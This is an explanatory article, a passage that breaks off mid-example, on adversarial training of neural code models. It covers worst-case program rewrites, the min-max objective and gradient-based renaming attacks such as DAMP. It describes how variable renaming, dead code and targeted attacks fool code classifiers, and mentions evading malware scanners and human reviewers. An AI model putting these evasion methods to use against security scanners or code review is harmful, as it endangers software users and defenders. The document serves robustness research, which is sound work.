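# Adversarial training of neural code models against worst-case program transformations

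## Code models, adversarial rewrites and the min-max objective

Adversarial training of code models trains a neural network to keep its answer about a piece of source code stable when someone rewrites the code in a way that should not matter, such as renaming a variable, adding a statement that never runs, or logging an extra line. The program still does its job after the rewrite, but a network with ordinary training often changes its answer. Adversarial training searches for the rewrite that most worsens the network's answer during training, and adjusts the network to withstand it.

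Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues give an example in *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code* (2020) using code2seq, a model that suggests a name for a Java method from its body. Alon, Levy and colleagues introduced the model in *code2seq* (2018). It correctly predicted `indexOfTarget` for one method, but predicted `search` when the body also contained some logging statements. Although `search` is not an absurd name for code that looks for a target, the prediction should have stayed the same because the logging did not change what the method did.

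A *semantics-preserving transformation* rewrites a program without changing its behaviour. Renaming a local variable is the standard example. A *label-preserving transformation* may change the behaviour but keeps the correct answer for the task (here, the name of the method) the same. Adding a log line is label-preserving but not semantics-preserving, because it produces new output.

Researchers ran most of the experiments in this field between 2018 and 2023, on models that are tiny by 2026 standards (code2seq, for example, has 37 million parameters). Newer models still have the problem. *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* (2025) tested whether large language models could predict the outputs of programs after five kinds of semantics-preserving transformation, and even the models that scored best on the original programs often changed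 their predictions.

### What the models take as input

The simplest design treats code as text. A lexer splits the source into tokens (names, operators, brackets), and a sequence-to-sequence (seq2seq) network, of the kind built for machine translation, turns them into an output sequence such as a name. These networks were usually LSTMs, recurrent networks that process their input one token at a time.

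Path-based models start from the abstract syntax tree that a parser builds from a program. The inner nodes, or nonterminals, represent structures such as a loop or a variable declaration. The leaves, or terminals, hold mostly names and values that the programmer chose. In *code2vec*, Alon, Zilberstein and colleagues (2018) converted pairs of leaves, each with the tree path joining them, into vectors and computed an average of the vectors using learned weights. The model uses this average to pick a complete method name from those in its training data. Code2seq encodes the same kind of path node by node with an LSTM and generates the name word by word. It samples 200 paths per method and draws a new sample at every training step.

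Tree paths were used partly in the hope that they would change less than tokens when the same code is written differently. Alon and colleagues show two Java methods that count how often a character occurs in a string, one with a `for` loop and one with a `do-while` loop. Their token sequences look quite different, while some of their tree paths differ in a single node. But the leaves of these paths still contain names, and code2vec relies heavily on them. When Alon and colleagues hid all leaf values from a trained code2vec model, its score for method naming fell from 58.4 to 12.3; when they hid the paths and kept the values, it fell only to 40.6. The model had names available throughout its training, so this test probably understates what a model could learn from structure alone. Still, the reliance on names explains why renaming is such an effective attack, since anyone can change the names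 without changing what the program does.

Graph neural networks (GNNs) also start with the syntax tree but add edges to it. For example, *Adversarial Robustness for Code* (Bielik and Vechev, 2020) connects different uses of the same variable, and connects each return statement to its function's declaration. The network passes numerical messages along the edges, so information about a variable can reach a distant line of the program in a few steps.

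CodeBERT and its relatives return to treating code as tokens. They are Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. Their developers first train them on a large general collection of code and text, and other people then fine-tune them, continuing the training on a smaller set of labelled examples for one task. The fine-tuned models are still vulnerable to adversarial rewrites. *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (2022) describes a renaming attack on models fine-tuned from CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT.

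### The tasks and how to score them

Method naming is the task of the opening example. A human-written name gives a free label for every method in a public repository, which is why Alon and colleagues could train on 14 million methods. Exact match would be a harsh way to score it, so researchers split names into sub-tokens, ignore upper and lower case, and count the overlap. Precision is the share of predicted sub-tokens that occur in the true name, recall is the share of the true sub-tokens that the model predicted, and the F1 score combines the two:

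$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

For a method called `countLines`, the prediction `linesCount` counts as fully correct because word order doesn't matter. The prediction `count` has perfect precision but a recall of one half, for an F1 of 0.67. `countBlankLines` has perfect recall and a precision of two thirds, for an F1 of 0.8. `search` scores zero against `indexOfTarget`, even though it may sound sensible, so a drop in F1 under attack can include answers that a programmer would have accepted.

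Other tasks have a single right answer. In code classification, the model sorts programs by what they do. *Generating Adversarial Examples for Holding Robustness of Source Code Processing Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses a data set with 104 programming problems, and the model must identify which of them a C or C++ program solves. Their tree-based classifier reached 98.2% on unmodified test programs. In clone detection, the model decides whether two pieces of code do the same thing.

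In type inference, the model predicts the type of each variable or expression, such as number or string. Bielik and Vechev show how renaming a variable can mislead the model, using a short function that converts a colour code. After they rename the parameter `hex` to `color`, the model labels the parameter a number, although it is a string, and also mislabels a `substring` call. It still labels the result of the conversion correctly, but with much lower confidence.

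GNNs are often applied to VarMisuse, a task from *Learning to Represent Programs with Graphs* (2017) in which the model must fill a blank with one of the variables in scope. In *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019) made such a model choose the field `SourceType` instead of the correct `DestinationType`. They changed only the name of a local variable in a different method, from `destination` to `scsqbhj`. The two fields have the same type, so the compiler would not catch the resulting bug.

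### From ordinary training to the worst case

Ordinary training picks the weights that make the model's average error on the training programs small:

$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[L(w, x, y)\big]$$

Here $w$ stands for the weights of the network, $x$ for a program, $y$ for the correct answer, and $D$ for the distribution of the pairs $(x, y)$. The loss $L$ is usually the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. This formula does not account for rewrites. If the training set contains only sorting methods with a parameter called `array`, a model can reach a low loss and still fail when the parameter has any other name.

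Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside the formula. They worked with images; for programs the objective becomes

$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{q \in Q(x)} L(w, q(x), y)\Big]$$

Here $Q(x)$ is the set of rewrites that the attacker may apply to program $x$, and $q$ is one of them, so $q(x)$ is the rewritten program. The label $y$ stays the same, which is correct only if every rewrite in $Q(x)$ at least preserves the label. The *inner maximization* searches for the rewrite with the highest loss, and the *outer minimization* changes the weights to reduce that loss.

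An example from Yefet and colleagues shows how much the two objectives can differ. Code2vec assigns 98.54% probability to the name `sort` for a Java method that sorts an array. The loss is $-\ln 0.9854$, or about 0.015, so ordinary training has almost nothing left to correct. Renaming the variable `array` to `ttypes` makes the model assign 99.97% to `contains`. That leaves at most 0.03% for `sort`, so the loss is at least 8.1, and under the min-max objective this program is among the most important in the training set.

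For images, $Q$ has a simple form. Mądry and colleagues let the attacker change each pixel by at most a small fixed amount. A person cannot see such a change, so the label stays correct. Pixel values are also continuous, so the attacker can use the gradient of the loss (its slope with respect to the input) to choose which way to change each pixel.

Programs have no equivalent of this nudge. There is no name a tenth of the way from `array` to `ttypes`, and as Yefet and colleagues point out, every change to code is perceptible. The rewritten program must also compile and behave as before, so a new name must replace the old one everywhere the variable occurs, without colliding with another variable. The size of a change also doesn't indicate how much it will disrupt the model's predictions. Bielik and Vechev note that a single discrete change can disturb predictions throughout a program, and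 is far more disruptive than a slight change to a pixel. Researchers therefore define $Q$ for code by listing kinds of rewrite, rather than by choosing a distance as they do for images.

The min-max objective is attractive because if the worst-case loss for a program is low, then by definition no allowed rewrite of that program fools the model. But this guarantee requires finding the maximum. For images, Mądry and colleagues restarted their gradient search from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and got nearly the same loss each time. This is decent evidence, though not proof, that much worse changes are hard to find by gradient methods. Yefet and colleagues knew of no work that gave guarantees for discrete inputs such as programs. If a search finds no rewrite that fools the model, the model may be robust or the search may be weak.

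### Three procedures that share a name

Papers on code models use "adversarial training" for quite different procedures, so their results are not always comparable.

*Data augmentation* trains the model on randomly transformed copies of programs. This replaces the maximum in the formula with an average over random rewrites. The difference is large when harmful rewrites are rare. Suppose one variable name in 10,000 breaks the model on a given program, and the model is trained on one random renaming of that program in each of ten passes over the data. The chance that the harmful name appears during training is about 0.1%.

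*Adversarial fine-tuning* uses a search to generate adversarial examples, then trains a model further on them after its ordinary training has finished. Researchers often generate these examples only once. Yefet and colleagues tested a version that makes a single extra pass over the training set, using only the adversarial copies.

*Min-max training*, which is adversarial training in the strict sense, repeats the search against the current weights as they change. The repetition matters because a model that has learned to ignore `ttypes` may now fail on some other name, which a fixed collection of old examples will not contain. The method Yefet and colleagues call adversarial training is close to this. It adds the loss on the original program to the loss on a version perturbed by one step of their own attack.

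Some procedures fall between these categories. Zhang and colleagues describe adversarial training as "similar to data augmentation". They attack a trained classifier, add the successful attacks to the training set, and train a new model of the same design from scratch. Unlike plain augmentation, this procedure searches for inputs that fool a model, but it runs the search against the old model, not against the new one during training.

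The looser usage is still current. A large survey, *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), presents "adversarial training through data augmentation" as the main emerging defence against disguised malicious code, by which it means adding automatically obfuscated snippets to the training data. *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (2026) fine-tunes code models on data sets built with changes to characters, words and sentences. Either approach may help, but neither description includes searching again for worst-case transformations as the model changes during training, and evidence for one procedure does not automatically apply to another.

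### Where the idea came from

The main ideas appeared within about half a year. In October 2019, Yefet and colleagues presented what they describe as the first *targeted* attack on code models, which forces a model to give a wrong answer chosen by the attacker. According to Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues, the defence in that work was to detect variable names that look out of place. Zhang and colleagues published their renaming attack, which uses random sampling and needs no gradients, at the AAAI conference in 2020. In February 2020, two groups independently applied the min-max objective to code. Bielik and Vechev used it for type inference, combining it with a model that can decline to answer and a method for removing irrelevant parts of the program graph. Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues, whose conference paper appeared only in March 2022 according to the references in *Metamorphic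 Testing of Deep Code Models* (2025), asked whether training can protect a model against sequences of rewrites. They defined the *k-adversary*, an attacker who may apply $k$ transformations in sequence from a fixed set. With $k = 2$, for example, the attacker can rename a variable and then insert a statement that never runs.

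## Choosing the transformations the model must withstand

Calling a code model robust means little without specifying which transformations it must withstand. In the min-max objective, these form the set $Q(x)$. The attack searches only this set, so a model could be perfectly robust to renaming and still fail when a programmer adds a log line. Bielik and Vechev ran into this limit even with a fairly broad set. They trained type-inference models to predict a type only when almost certain, and several of the remaining errors on test samples involved code structures that neither the training data nor the chosen transformations covered.

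The list of transformations can also be too broad. If some of them change the correct answer, training pushes the model towards wrong labels. If many of them are rewrites that nobody would make, the model may have to ignore useful evidence to withstand them.

### The k-adversary

Ramakrishnan and colleagues build the set from a short menu of transformations. Write $\mathcal{T}$ for the menu, $\mathcal{X}$ for the set of all programs and $\mathcal{R}$ for the set of parameters, such as new variable names. Each transformation in $\mathcal{T}$ is a function

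$$t: \mathcal{R} \times \mathcal{X} \to \mathcal{X}$$

that takes a parameter and a program and returns a rewritten program. Some transformations ignore the parameter: turning `x > 0` into `0 < x` needs no new name. An attack $q$ is a sequence of $k$ transformations, each with its own parameter:

$$q(x) = t_k(r_k, \ldots\, t_2(r_2, t_1(r_1, x)))$$

With $\mathcal{Q}^k$ for the set of all such sequences, the k-adversary solves

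$$\max_{q \in \mathcal{Q}^k} L(w, q(x), y)$$

The order of the transformations can matter. Adding a print statement and then wrapping the method in a `try` block puts the print inside the block, while the reverse order can leave it outside. In practice, the algorithm keeps the original program when no rewrite raises the loss.

The set is enormous even with only a few transformations. Eight transformations give $8^5 = 32{,}768$ sequences of length five, not counting the choice of parameters for each transformation. The models in these experiments have an input vocabulary of 15,000 words, so renaming the three parameters of a single function allows about 3.4 trillion combinations. Ramakrishnan and colleagues prove that the general problem is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. But their proof uses sequences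 of exponential length and an artificial transformation that simulates automata, so it doesn't show how hard the problem is for a few simple rewrites and a small $k$. Their attack first produces a program sketch, which is a rewritten program with holes where names or strings should go, and then fills the holes in a separate step.

### Eight transformations and their separate effects

The following Java method has something for every transformation on the menu. A method-naming model sees the body and should predict `contains`.

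```java
boolean contains(int target) {
    int i = 0;
    while (i < this.size) {
        if (this.items[i] == target) return true;
        i++;
    }
    return false;
}
```

Seven of the eight transformations need exactly one new word, and the table uses `queue` for it. The last two columns show how much F1 dropped when Ramakrishnan and colleagues applied each transformation alone, with a random word and with a word chosen by gradient. Without an attack, seq2seq had an F1 of 37.8 and code2seq 41.4 on these Java methods.

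| Transformation | Applied to `contains` | seq2seq, random / gradient | code2seq, random / gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add dead code | `if (false) { int queue = 0; }` | 4.0 / 7.7 | 1.4 / 2.9 |
| Insert a print statement | `System.out.println("queue");` | 2.7 / 6.1 | 3.8 / 10.2 |
| Rename a field | `this.size` becomes `this.queue` | 2.3 / 5.4 | 2.0 / 2.0 |
| Rename a local variable | `i` becomes `queue` | 0.3 / 2.2 | 0.0 / 2.5 |
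| Rename a parameter | `target` becomes `queue` | 0.3 / 3.0 | 0.3 / 4.7 |
| Replace true or false | `true` becomes `("queue" == "queue")` | 0.0 / 0.7 | 0.2 / 0.5 |
| Unroll a while loop | one copy of the loop body runs ahead of the loop | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.4 / 0.4 |
| Wrap in try/catch | `try { ... } catch (Exception queue) { throw queue; }` | 2.5 / 9.4 | 1.4 / 7.8 |

The choice of word often matters more than the choice of transformation. Renaming a local variable can lower code2seq's score by 2.5 points, but a test with random names would show no drop. Seq2seq loses either 2.5 or 9.4 points depending on the name given to one caught exception. A description of $Q(x)$ therefore has to include the permitted words as well as the kinds of rewrite.

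Inserting dead code, print statements or try/catch blocks is among the most damaging transformations, which Ramakrishnan and colleagues attribute to the new tokens these add to the program. Some of the gap may also come from how often each transformation applies, because any method can take a print statement but loop unrolling requires a `while` loop. The renaming figures are probably low because each transformation changes only one randomly chosen name, and the method's other names still reveal a lot.

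A transformation that has no effect alone can still be worth including. Unrolling, for example, does not affect seq2seq by itself, but it makes the other attacks stronger when the adversary combines them. An adversary that can pick the most harmful of the eight transformations for each method lowers seq2seq's score by 14.5 points and code2seq's by 16.8, far more than any single transformation does.

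The ranking in the table doesn't carry over to other models and tasks. In *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code*, Du, Wen and colleagues (2023) attacked CodeBERT, CodeGPT and PLBART, three Transformers trained on code. They combined common structural rewrites into one attack, StyleTransfer, which adds log statements, dead code and try/catch blocks, swaps `for` and `while` loops, turns `switch` into `if`, reorders conditions and independent statements, and flips boolean variables throughout a program. On average, StyleTransfer succeeded on 12.12% of programs, while MHM, a renaming attack by Zhang and colleagues, succeeded on 57.83%. MHM can replace many names in a program, so these figures don't compare one rename with one inserted statement.

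An attack's success also depends on the task. In clone detection, StyleTransfer succeeded on less than 1% of programs. Du and colleagues suspect that the training pairs already contain such edits, since real clones often differ by an added or moved statement. In vulnerability detection with PLBART, StyleTransfer's success rate was 25.58%, slightly higher than MHM's.

### Rewrites that keep the correct answer

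Ramakrishnan and colleagues call all eight of their transformations semantics-preserving, but the one that inserts a print statement changes the program's output, as any log line would, and preserves only the label. The difference hardly matters for method naming, and for type inference, transformations can change a program's behavior much more and still preserve the label.

Bielik and Vechev let the attacker replace the number `2` with `7`, the string `"get"` with `"load"`, or `true` with `false`. These changes can alter what the program computes, but they keep the value's type the same. The attacker may also add a parameter to a function or an extra argument to a call, so that `inc(x)` becomes `inc(x, expr)`, where `expr` is taken from the program or built at random from constants. Other rewrites are meant to preserve behaviour, such as replacing an expression with `[expr, expr][0]`, which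 builds a two-element list and takes the first element. If the expression is a function call with side effects, the call now runs twice, but this would do no harm in type inference because the expression's type stays the same.

The same edits would make the labels wrong for other tasks. Changing `true` to `false` in a line that switches on certificate checking can turn safe code into vulnerable code, and a vulnerability detector should then change its answer. In code classification, a new constant can make a program solve a different exercise from the one it is labeled with.

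Renaming has the same problem, although it looks safer. Suppose a method's body is `return this.size;` and its correct name is `getSize`. If the field is renamed to `weight`, a programmer would call the method `getWeight`, but the training label is still `getSize`, so the loss penalizes the model for the sensible answer. This may explain the odd result for field renaming in the table, where code2seq loses 2.0 points whether the new name is random or chosen by gradient. The drop seems to come from losing the old name, whatever replaces it. Du and colleagues report the same concern from earlier work on code summarization, where a model describes code in English. If the new names mean something different, the summary arguably should change too.

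Authorship attribution, where the model must identify who wrote a program, is the hardest case. *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models* (Dipongkor, Yao and Moran, 2025) lists naming conventions, structure and formatting among the main evidence. Renaming every variable doesn't change who wrote the original, so in that sense the label is still correct, but the renaming may remove the evidence for it. A model that has learned to ignore names also can't use them as evidence on ordinary programs.

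The LeetCode data from Dipongkor and colleagues give an idea of how much accuracy an attribution model could lose if a rewrite erased style. The data consist of solutions to short programming puzzles, and many C++ authors solve the same puzzle in a similar style. Attribution reached only 64% accuracy on C++, although C++ made up 62% of the samples. It reached 94% on C#, which made up 2% of the samples, but C# had only four authors and so was an easier problem. Dipongkor and colleagues attribute the gap to the smaller variation in style among C++ authors. A rewrite that erases style would reduce that variation in every language, and accuracy would tend to fall.

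Still, a forensic investigator may want robustness to renaming, because a suspect can rename identifiers to avoid detection. The investigator then accepts lower accuracy on ordinary code to make evasion harder. In type inference, robustness to renaming sacrifices little accuracy, since the types don't depend on the names.

### Checking that a rewrite is valid

A transformation that preserves behaviour on paper can still break a particular program. Consider a class with one field and one method:

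```java
class Account {
    int balance = 100;

    int afterFee(int fee) {
        int rest = balance - fee;
        return rest;
    }
}
```

An attack renames the parameter `fee` to `balance`, at its declaration and at every use:

```java
    int afterFee(int balance) {
        int rest = balance - balance;
        return rest;
    }
```

The class still compiles, but the parameter now *shadows* the field, so `balance` inside the method refers to the parameter instead of the field. Every call to the method now returns 0, including `afterFee(5)`, which used to return 95. If the model changes its answer because the program behaves differently, the attack should not be counted as a success.

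ALERT, the attack in *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code*, guards against this with a few rules. It renames only local variables that the snippet itself defines and initializes, and it skips any that share a name with a field. It rejects illegal new names, such as reserved words, and accepts only names that occur nowhere else in the snippet. The last rule would have blocked `balance`. The rules still miss some cases, such as when a C macro defined in another file refers to a variable by name. Renaming the variable then breaks the macro, although nothing in the snippet looks wrong.

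When an attack changes several names at once, different variables must also get different new names. Ramakrishnan and colleagues enforce this for the holes in their rewritten programs. In Java, giving two local variables in the same scope one name usually causes a compile error. Python has no declarations, so giving `low` and `high` the same name would turn `low = 0` and `high = 10` into two assignments to one variable without raising an error. Parameters and fields need more care than locals because code elsewhere may use their names. For example, a Python caller can write `contains(target=3)`, and a renamed field needs the same change in every file that refers to it.

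Compiling the transformed code catches another group of errors. The print and dead-code transformations randomly insert a statement at either the start or the end of the method. The `contains` method ends with `return false;`, and Java rejects any statement after it as unreachable, so an attack has to skip that position or move the statement. However, research data often can't be compiled because many data sets contain single methods without the surrounding project.

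Running tests is the strongest of these checks. Dipongkor and colleagues collected only LeetCode solutions that the site had accepted, so they could submit a rewritten program and see whether it still passed. Earlier authorship data sets had no tests. Passing shows only that the program behaves correctly on the inputs tried, but testing would be enough to catch the `Account` example.

Published transformations can be hard to reuse. *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* (2025) found 94 transformations in 28 publications and chose four publications to build on, but could use only 16 of the 39 transformations available there. Some of the other 23 had errors in edge cases, but differences in programming language and purpose also ruled transformations out, so 23 out of 39 is not an error rate. The paper recommends a shared framework with proofs that each transformation is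 correct.

### Whether the rewritten code should look natural

A rewrite can pass all of these checks and still look unnatural. Zhou Yang and colleagues, who built ALERT, give the example of a C function `buffer_empty` in which MHM renames the parameter `buffer` to `qmp_async_cmd_handler`. The model changes its answer although the function behaves the same, but no programmer would choose that name. ALERT also changes the same model's answer, by renaming `buffer` to `queue`. Yang and colleagues argue that only examples that look natural, like the second, should count, because people read code too. An attacker who wants to slip a vulnerability into a shared project has to get past a reviewer, and Yang and colleagues cite a finding by Tao and colleagues that bad names or broken coding conventions led to the rejection of 21.7% of patches in the Eclipse and Mozilla projects.

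Four programmers rated 100 short C snippets on a scale from 1 to 5, according to whether the new name looked natural and kept the original meaning. ALERT scored 3.95 on average. The paper gives MHM's score as 2.18 in one place and 1.86 in another, both far lower. *Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models* (2023) repeated the design with other participants, who gave ALERT about 4.5 and CARROT, another renaming attack, 2.94.

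Mu, Xu and colleagues (2025) reached a much harsher verdict in *Evaluate-and-Purify*. They had GPT-4 score successful attacks on the same 1-to-5 scale, and ALERT averaged 1.94 and MHM 1.16. They counted more than 80% of the examples from attacks such as ALERT as detectably unnatural. GPT-4 ranked the two attacks in the same order as the human raters did, but scored ALERT about two points lower. The two measurements differ in ways that could matter. Yang and colleagues limited their snippets to 200 tokens and asked about the renamed variables, whereas GPT-4 was told to examine every identifier and look for problems. Both GPT-4 and the human raters saw the original program beside the rewritten one, whereas a code reviewer usually sees only the rewritten one. It is fairly safe to say that ALERT's names are better than random ones, but much less clear whether they would get past a careful reviewer.

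Requiring natural names seems to make attacks weaker. In Du and colleagues' experiments, ALERT succeeded on 20.32% of programs, about a third of MHM's rate. The two attacks also search differently, so the names can't explain the whole gap, but Du and colleagues found the same trade-off between naturalness and success across the attacks they compared. They suggest that strange names may succeed because they make the program unlike the data the model has seen.

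Structural rewrites can look unnatural too. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Neural Program Repair with Natural Robustness Testing*, Le-Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) applied 18 transformations from the literature to real Java bugs and had ten developers judge over a thousand of the results. The developers found 58.8% natural and 19.3% unnatural, and at the level of whole statements the unnatural share reached 62.4%. In interviews before the survey, three of four senior developers said they weren't sure what "natural" meant here, so the researchers first drew up criteria with them.

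Only 52.4% of the inputs that exposed a lack of robustness in the repair tools came from natural rewrites. When Le-Cong and colleagues excluded the others, the tools' relative robustness changed considerably. Natural rewrites alone still changed the tools' predictions for between 8.8% and 29.4% of the bugs, so unnatural test cases don't fully explain the weakness.

For a tool that helps honest programmers, these results are a good reason to leave out strange rewrites. The case is weaker in security, because a malware author doesn't care whether variable names look natural, and a human may never read the code if an automatic scanner makes the decision. Strange names might reveal the attack, as Mu and colleagues propose, but only if the defender checks for them.

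A model that withstands every valid name also withstands the natural ones, so the wider set would be safer if the search found all the worst cases, but it finds only some. If training keeps finding strange names like `qmp_async_cmd_handler`, the model may learn to discount strange names and remain just as easy to fool with a natural one like `queue`. Bielik and Vechev suggest concentrating on the edits that developers commonly make, especially where no model can withstand everything. That suits a type-inference tool in a code editor, but a malware scanner trained this way would be weakest against uncommon edits, which an attacker is free to choose.

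## Finding the worst names and strings with gradients

Even a small attack leaves too many options to test one by one. There are 3.4 trillion ways to rename three parameters from a 15,000-word vocabulary, and a computer that ran the model on 10,000 renamed copies per second would need more than ten years to test them all. It could test the 32,768 possible sequences of five transformations in about three seconds, but each sequence has its own names and strings to choose. Most of the practical difficulty is in choosing these names and strings, and gradients help with that.

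### Scoring every word with one backward pass

During training, backpropagation computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. An attacker can hold the weights fixed and use backpropagation to compute how the loss would respond to a small change in the input. This is a *white-box* attack, meaning that it requires access to the weights.

A program normally stores an input word as an integer, its position in the vocabulary, but an integer has no useful derivative. The attack therefore represents the word as a *one-hot vector* with 15,000 entries, all zero except for a one at the word's position. Multiplying this vector by the embedding matrix (a table with one learned vector per word) gives the word's embedding, and the derivative of a multiplication is easy to compute.

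Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at some place in the program. If the attacker replaces word $a$, with embedding $e_a$, by word $b$, with embedding $e_b$, the estimated change in the loss is

$$L_{\text{new}} - L_{\text{old}} \approx (e_b - e_a) \cdot g$$

The term $e_a \cdot g$ is the same for every replacement, so the best candidate is the word with the highest $e_b \cdot g$. One matrix multiplication computes this score for the whole vocabulary.

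In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) used this estimate to fool text classifiers by changing single characters. Their method scores every possible change with one forward pass and one backward pass, whereas computing the exact losses takes a forward pass for each change. With three variables and 15,000 candidate words, finding the best single renaming exactly would take 45,000 forward passes.

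Here is a small example with two-dimensional embeddings. Suppose an attack has inserted `if (false) { int HOLE = 0; }` and must choose a name for the hole. The hole contains a placeholder with embedding $(0, 0)$, and the gradient there is $(0.5, -1.0)$. The vocabulary has three words:

| Candidate | Embedding | Score |
|---|---|---|
| `queue` | (1, 0) | 0.5 |
| `count` | (0, 1) | −1.0 |
| `parser` | (1, −1) | 1.5 |

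The attack chooses `parser`, then runs the model on the finished program to see what the loss really is.

A variable usually occurs more than once, so Ramakrishnan and colleagues average the gradient over all its occurrences. Suppose the hole is now a parameter that occurs twice, with gradient $(0.5, -1.0)$ at its declaration and $(0.3, 1.6)$ where the method uses it. The average is $(0.4, 0.3)$, so `queue` scores 0.4, `count` 0.3 and `parser` 0.1. `parser` now scores lowest, although it scored highest at the declaration. If `queue` scores highest for two variables, one of them has to take its next-highest-scoring word to keep the names distinct.

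### DAMP

Yefet and colleagues built their attack, DAMP (Discrete Adversarial Manipulation of Programs), around this idea. It changes one variable name, or adds one unused variable and chooses its name. Let $v$ be the one-hot vector of the current name and $\eta$ the size of the step. An untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong answer, moves towards higher loss on the correct answer $y$:

$$v' = v + \eta \nabla_v L(w, x, y)$$

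A targeted attack moves towards lower loss on a wrong answer $y_{\text{bad}}$ that the attacker has picked:

$$v' = v - \eta \nabla_v L(w, x, y_{\text{bad}})$$

The result $v'$ is no longer one-hot, so DAMP takes the name with the largest entry. The old name's entry starts at one, so it would still be the largest after a very small step. The attack therefore has to take a large step or exclude the old name, and the gradient then determines which name it picks.

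One step is often not enough, so DAMP runs a breadth-first search. The *width* is the number of top-scoring names it tries at each step, and the *depth* is the number of steps. DAMP computes a new gradient after each renaming. For code2vec, Yefet and colleagues set both width and depth to 2, so the search tries at most two names in the first step and four in the second. The search takes a few seconds at most.

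The graph models in the experiments build each name's representation from its characters, so DAMP computes gradients for characters instead of whole names. It can therefore produce names that no programmer has used, such as `scsqbhj` in the VarMisuse example. The search had width 1 and depth 3 for a gated graph neural network (GGNN). It needed a depth of 10 for GNN-FiLM, a newer design in which each message depends on the nodes at both ends of an edge.

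The table gives the share of correct predictions that each untargeted attack changed. The random attack had as many tries as DAMP.

| Model and change | Random choice | DAMP |
|---|---|---|
| code2vec, rename a variable | 65.9% | 94.0% |
| code2vec, add an unused variable | 45.1% | 78.2% |
| GGNN, rename a variable | 3.8% | 42.0% |
| GNN-FiLM, rename a variable | 4.4% | 16.5% |

Gradients make the larger relative difference for the graph models. In the tests by Yefet and colleagues, random renaming alone breaks two thirds of code2vec's predictions, whereas Ramakrishnan and colleagues found that giving a local variable a random name doesn't lower code2seq's F1 score. The first test was harsher because it allowed several tries per program and counted any change in the predicted name as a success, while an F1 score gives partial credit. Code2vec also relies heavily on names.

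The graph models' narrower task may explain part of their resistance. They choose from two to five variables, whereas code2vec chooses from about 200,000 method names, so there are many more wrong answers that a small change to its input could produce.

### When the linear score misleads

The score is a straight-line estimate based on the slope of the loss at the current embedding. Changing the word jumps to a different embedding, and the loss can curve along the way. In the unused-variable example, `parser` has a predicted rise of 1.5. Suppose the true change in loss, a fraction $t$ of the way from the placeholder to `parser`, is $1.5t - 2t^2$. The slope at the start is 1.5, but at $t = 1$ the loss has fallen by 0.5. The forward pass would reveal this, but a search of width 1 would have no other candidate to try at this step. A search of width 2 would also test `queue`, which might actually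 raise the loss by 0.4.

Choosing several words at once adds another source of error. Each gradient is computed with the rest of the program fixed, so it can't account for two names that are harmless separately but damaging together. Ebrahimi and colleagues deal with this by recomputing the gradient after each change and keeping several partly changed texts as candidates, a method known as beam search. It fooled their classifier more often than a greedy search that kept only one.

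DAMP's targeted results show that gradient search misses some successful names in practice. Yefet and colleagues compared DAMP with TFIDF, which scores each variable name by how often it occurs in methods with the target label, relative to how often it occurs overall. TFIDF doesn't use the model, but it beat DAMP at renaming for four of ten randomly chosen targets. When the target was `run`, TFIDF succeeded on 59.1% of methods and DAMP on 48.5%, so at least one method in ten had a successful renaming that DAMP didn't find.

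Springer, Reinstadler and O'Reilly (2020), in *STRATA*, also report that an attack without gradients can beat one that uses them, but their comparison is less direct. They found that words with long embedding vectors disrupt code2seq the most. A word's vector tends to be longer the more often the word appears in the training data, except for the most common words, so an attacker could pick words by frequency without seeing the model's weights. Renaming one local variable this way lowered code2seq's F1 from 42.5 to 32.8, and choosing directly by vector length lowered it to 31.6. The gradient-based renaming by Ramakrishnan and colleagues lowered it only from 41.4 to 38.9.

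However, the names in the *STRATA* comparison repeat one word five times, as in `nodeNodeNodeNodeNode`. Code2seq adds up the embeddings of the first five words in a name, so the repetition makes the vector five times as long as a single word's. When Springer and colleagues used a single word, selected by vector length, F1 on methods with a local variable fell only from 36.9 to 36.2. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the gradient picks the wrong word, and much better evidence that a search limited to one-word names misses some of the most damaging names.

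### Program sketches

The gradient can fill the holes in a program sketch, but the attack has to produce the sketch first. Ramakrishnan and colleagues handle this by combining gradients with enumeration. For example, adding dead code to the `contains` method from the previous section and renaming its parameter gives this sketch:

```java
boolean contains(int HOLE1) {
    if (false) { int HOLE2 = 0; }
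    int i = 0;
    while (i < this.size) {
        if (this.items[i] == HOLE1) return true;
        i++;
    }
    return false;
}
```

The search then goes as follows:

1. List the transformation sequences to try, and apply each one to the program to get a sketch.
2. Put placeholders in the holes of each sketch, and compute the gradient at every hole, averaging over the places where the same hole occurs.
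3. Fill each hole with the word that has the highest score, without using a name twice.
4. Run the model on the completed programs and keep the one with the highest loss.

The attack uses a width and depth of 1, so it takes one gradient step and considers one filling per sketch. This limits the computation, but a misleading score can lead the attack to choose a poor filling for a promising sketch.

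With $k = 1$, the attack can try all eight sequences. With $k = 5$, Ramakrishnan and colleagues sampled ten of the 32,768. Ten random draws have about a 65% chance of including one of the most harmful 10% of sequences, but only about a 10% chance of including one of the most harmful 1%, so the sample will often contain a fairly damaging sequence but nothing close to the worst. The attack also chooses at random where to apply a transformation, such as which local variable to rename. It therefore uses gradients to search over words but searches over places and structures at random, and a model may survive it only because the random draws missed more harmful choices.

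### Choosing the place as well as the word

Srikant, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Adversarial Computer Programs using Optimized Obfuscations*, use gradients to choose the places too. They call a place where the attacker may change or insert a word a *site*. Consider one of their examples, a short Python function:

```python
def foo():
    b = 0
    r = b + 5
```

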